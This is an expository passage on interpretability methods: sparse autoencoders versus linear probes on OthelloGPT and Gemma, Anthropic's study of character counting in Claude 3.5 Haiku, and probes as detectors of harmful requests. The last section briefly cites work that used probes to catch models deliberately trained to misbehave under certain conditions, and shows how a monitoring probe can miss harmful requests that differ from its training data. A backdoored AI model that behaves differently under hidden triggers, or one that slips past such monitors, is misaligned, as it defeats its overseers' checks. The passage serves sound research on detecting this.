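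Othello can be used to check what a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features misses, because the true state of the board is known. In *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found few individual features that matched the state of a square, although linear probes can read nearly the whole board. They presented this as one demonstration that the method may miss important features. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* suggests a less demanding test, whether many features together can reconstruct the board. By contrast, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favours sparse autoencoders over linear probes for Othello-GPT, on the grounds that they separate the parts of complex features better.

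In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on those features. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly, including a plain linear probe.

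With so many methods, one will often score best on a given task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, without using the test data. They did this once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

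The researchers had expected an advantage when training data were poor, because a probe using a short list of meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise. They tried as few as two training examples, reduced one answer to as little as 5 per cent of the examples, and reversed up to half the training labels. On average, the autoencoder probes brought no improvement in any of these conditions.

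Cao and colleagues found a case where autoencoders did help. They tried to detect illegal Othello moves by measuring the distance between the activations at one move and the next, without training on labelled violations. The detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 per cent of the time with ordinary activations and about 75 per cent with the best of eight autoencoder designs, against 50 per cent by chance. The gain is worth following up, but picking the best of eight designs favours the autoencoders, and the researchers left open whether these activations have any causal effect.

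One criticism of probing is that the researcher must choose the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders move that choice to a later stage, when someone has to decide what each feature means, usually from the examples that activate it most. Bolukbasi's experiment showed that such examples can be badly misleading. In T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, automatic labels often missed what features were doing in a counting task. *Decodability is Not Causality*, which used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a truth probe, cites a 2026 finding by Ma and colleagues that supposed "reasoning" features frequently just respond to particular words. As with probes, showing that the network uses a feature requires an intervention.

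### Counting characters along a curve

Anthropic has published the fullest account so far of how these methods can lead to an algorithm in a working language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives words and parts of words as numbers, which don't directly show how long a line is. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model gave the correct line breaks high probability at every width.

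Researchers studying how a language model predicts line breaks first tried probing and patching and made little progress. In hindsight, their probes had targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They got further with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had 10 million features, and a graph of how the active features influenced one another on one example. The graph showed the computation in outline. Features for position in the line and for line width activate features for the remaining space, which combine with features for the next word to predict a line break.

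Ten of the features followed the character count. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlapped, so two features were usually active at once. This suggested that the features were approximating a continuous curve. To see this curve, the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. In those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three.

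A linear probe had given no hint of this. It predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5 per cent of the variation, and someone who stopped there could easily have concluded that the count lies along a straight line. A simple helix shows how both can be true. Put the number n at the point

(cos n, sin n, n/10).

A probe that uses only the third coordinate recovers n perfectly. But if n grows by 0.5, the third coordinate changes by 0.05, while the point moves about 0.5 in the other two. Those two coordinates make it much easier to tell neighbouring numbers apart, but the linear probe does not use them. With one dimension per count, the model could separate the counts even better, but it would need 150 dimensions.

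Gurnee and colleagues then checked that the model uses the curve. Removing its dimensions from an early layer did substantial damage only where the next symbol was a line break. In a more precise test, they took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average activations for the original count with those for another count c:

h ← h − μ(original) + μ(c).

They did this in three early layers for the last two symbols. Changing only the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

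At this point they knew the features, their geometry and the fact that the model uses them, but not how it compares the count with the line width. For this they examined the weights of the attention heads. A head decides how much attention one position pays to another by multiplying their activations through a matrix of weights. In some heads this matrix rotates the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width at a certain offset. If both curves were simple circles, with count i at angle wi and width k at angle wk, a rotation by wr would make the product

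cos(w(k − i − r)),

which is largest when exactly r characters remain. The real curves are more complicated, but the principle is the same, and it resembles the last step of the Clock. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

The last step is easier because the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular parts of activation space, so a flat cut can separate words that fit from words that do not. The researchers also found that many attention heads each contribute a piece of the counting curve, because no single head's output varies enough to bend the whole curve. To test this further, they constructed character sequences that divert particular heads and disrupt the model's estimate of position, much as an optical illusion misleads a person.

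Probes were useful in this work once the researchers knew what to look for. They trained a separate probe for each of the 150 character counts and used the resulting directions to interpret the attention weights. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the geometric approach takes a lot of research time and is hardest to apply to concepts that, unlike a character count, have no obvious numerical scale.

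### When a correlation is enough

Some uses of probes do not require knowing whether the model uses the same direction as the probe, or for what purpose. Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests to its language model. The model already computes activations for every request, so a linear probe adds almost no computation. The company only needs the probe to flag the right requests. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used probes this way to catch models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave under certain conditions.

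A detector needs more than high accuracy, because harmful requests are usually rare and even an accurate probe can raise many false alarms. In an invented example, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 requests, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one flag in twelve is right. Such a probe could still be useful for choosing which requests to examine further, but not for blocking them.

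The correlation must also hold for the requests that users send. Imagine two units that are each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 when a request is harmful, and the second is 1 when it is written in the style of the people hired to write harmful examples. In the training data, harmful requests are at (1,1) and harmless ones, taken from ordinary customers, are at (0,0). A probe that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups weights the two units equally and classifies all the training data correctly. But a harmful request from an ordinary customer is at (1,0), which is on the boundary, and more training data from the same two sources would not move it.

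For eight of their tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary examples and tested them on 300 that differed, for example by being in another language or by having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Here too, they had hoped that probes based on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better, but these often did worse than plain linear probes.

One of these probes had to detect the phrase "living room". One of its eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, but another was automatically labeled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When the researchers kept only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, the score on the changed data rose by 0.024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The same step raised the score on a logical entailment task by 0.052. Some of the features evidently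 helped only with the original data.

*Decodability is Not Causality* cites another example from 2026, in which Sahoo and colleagues found that highly accurate probes can rely on the format of a task instead of the property they are supposed to detect. Testing on a random tenth of the data held back from training will not expose this, because those examples have the same format. The test examples need to come from a different source, preferably the one where the probe will be used, and the test needs repeating when that source changes.
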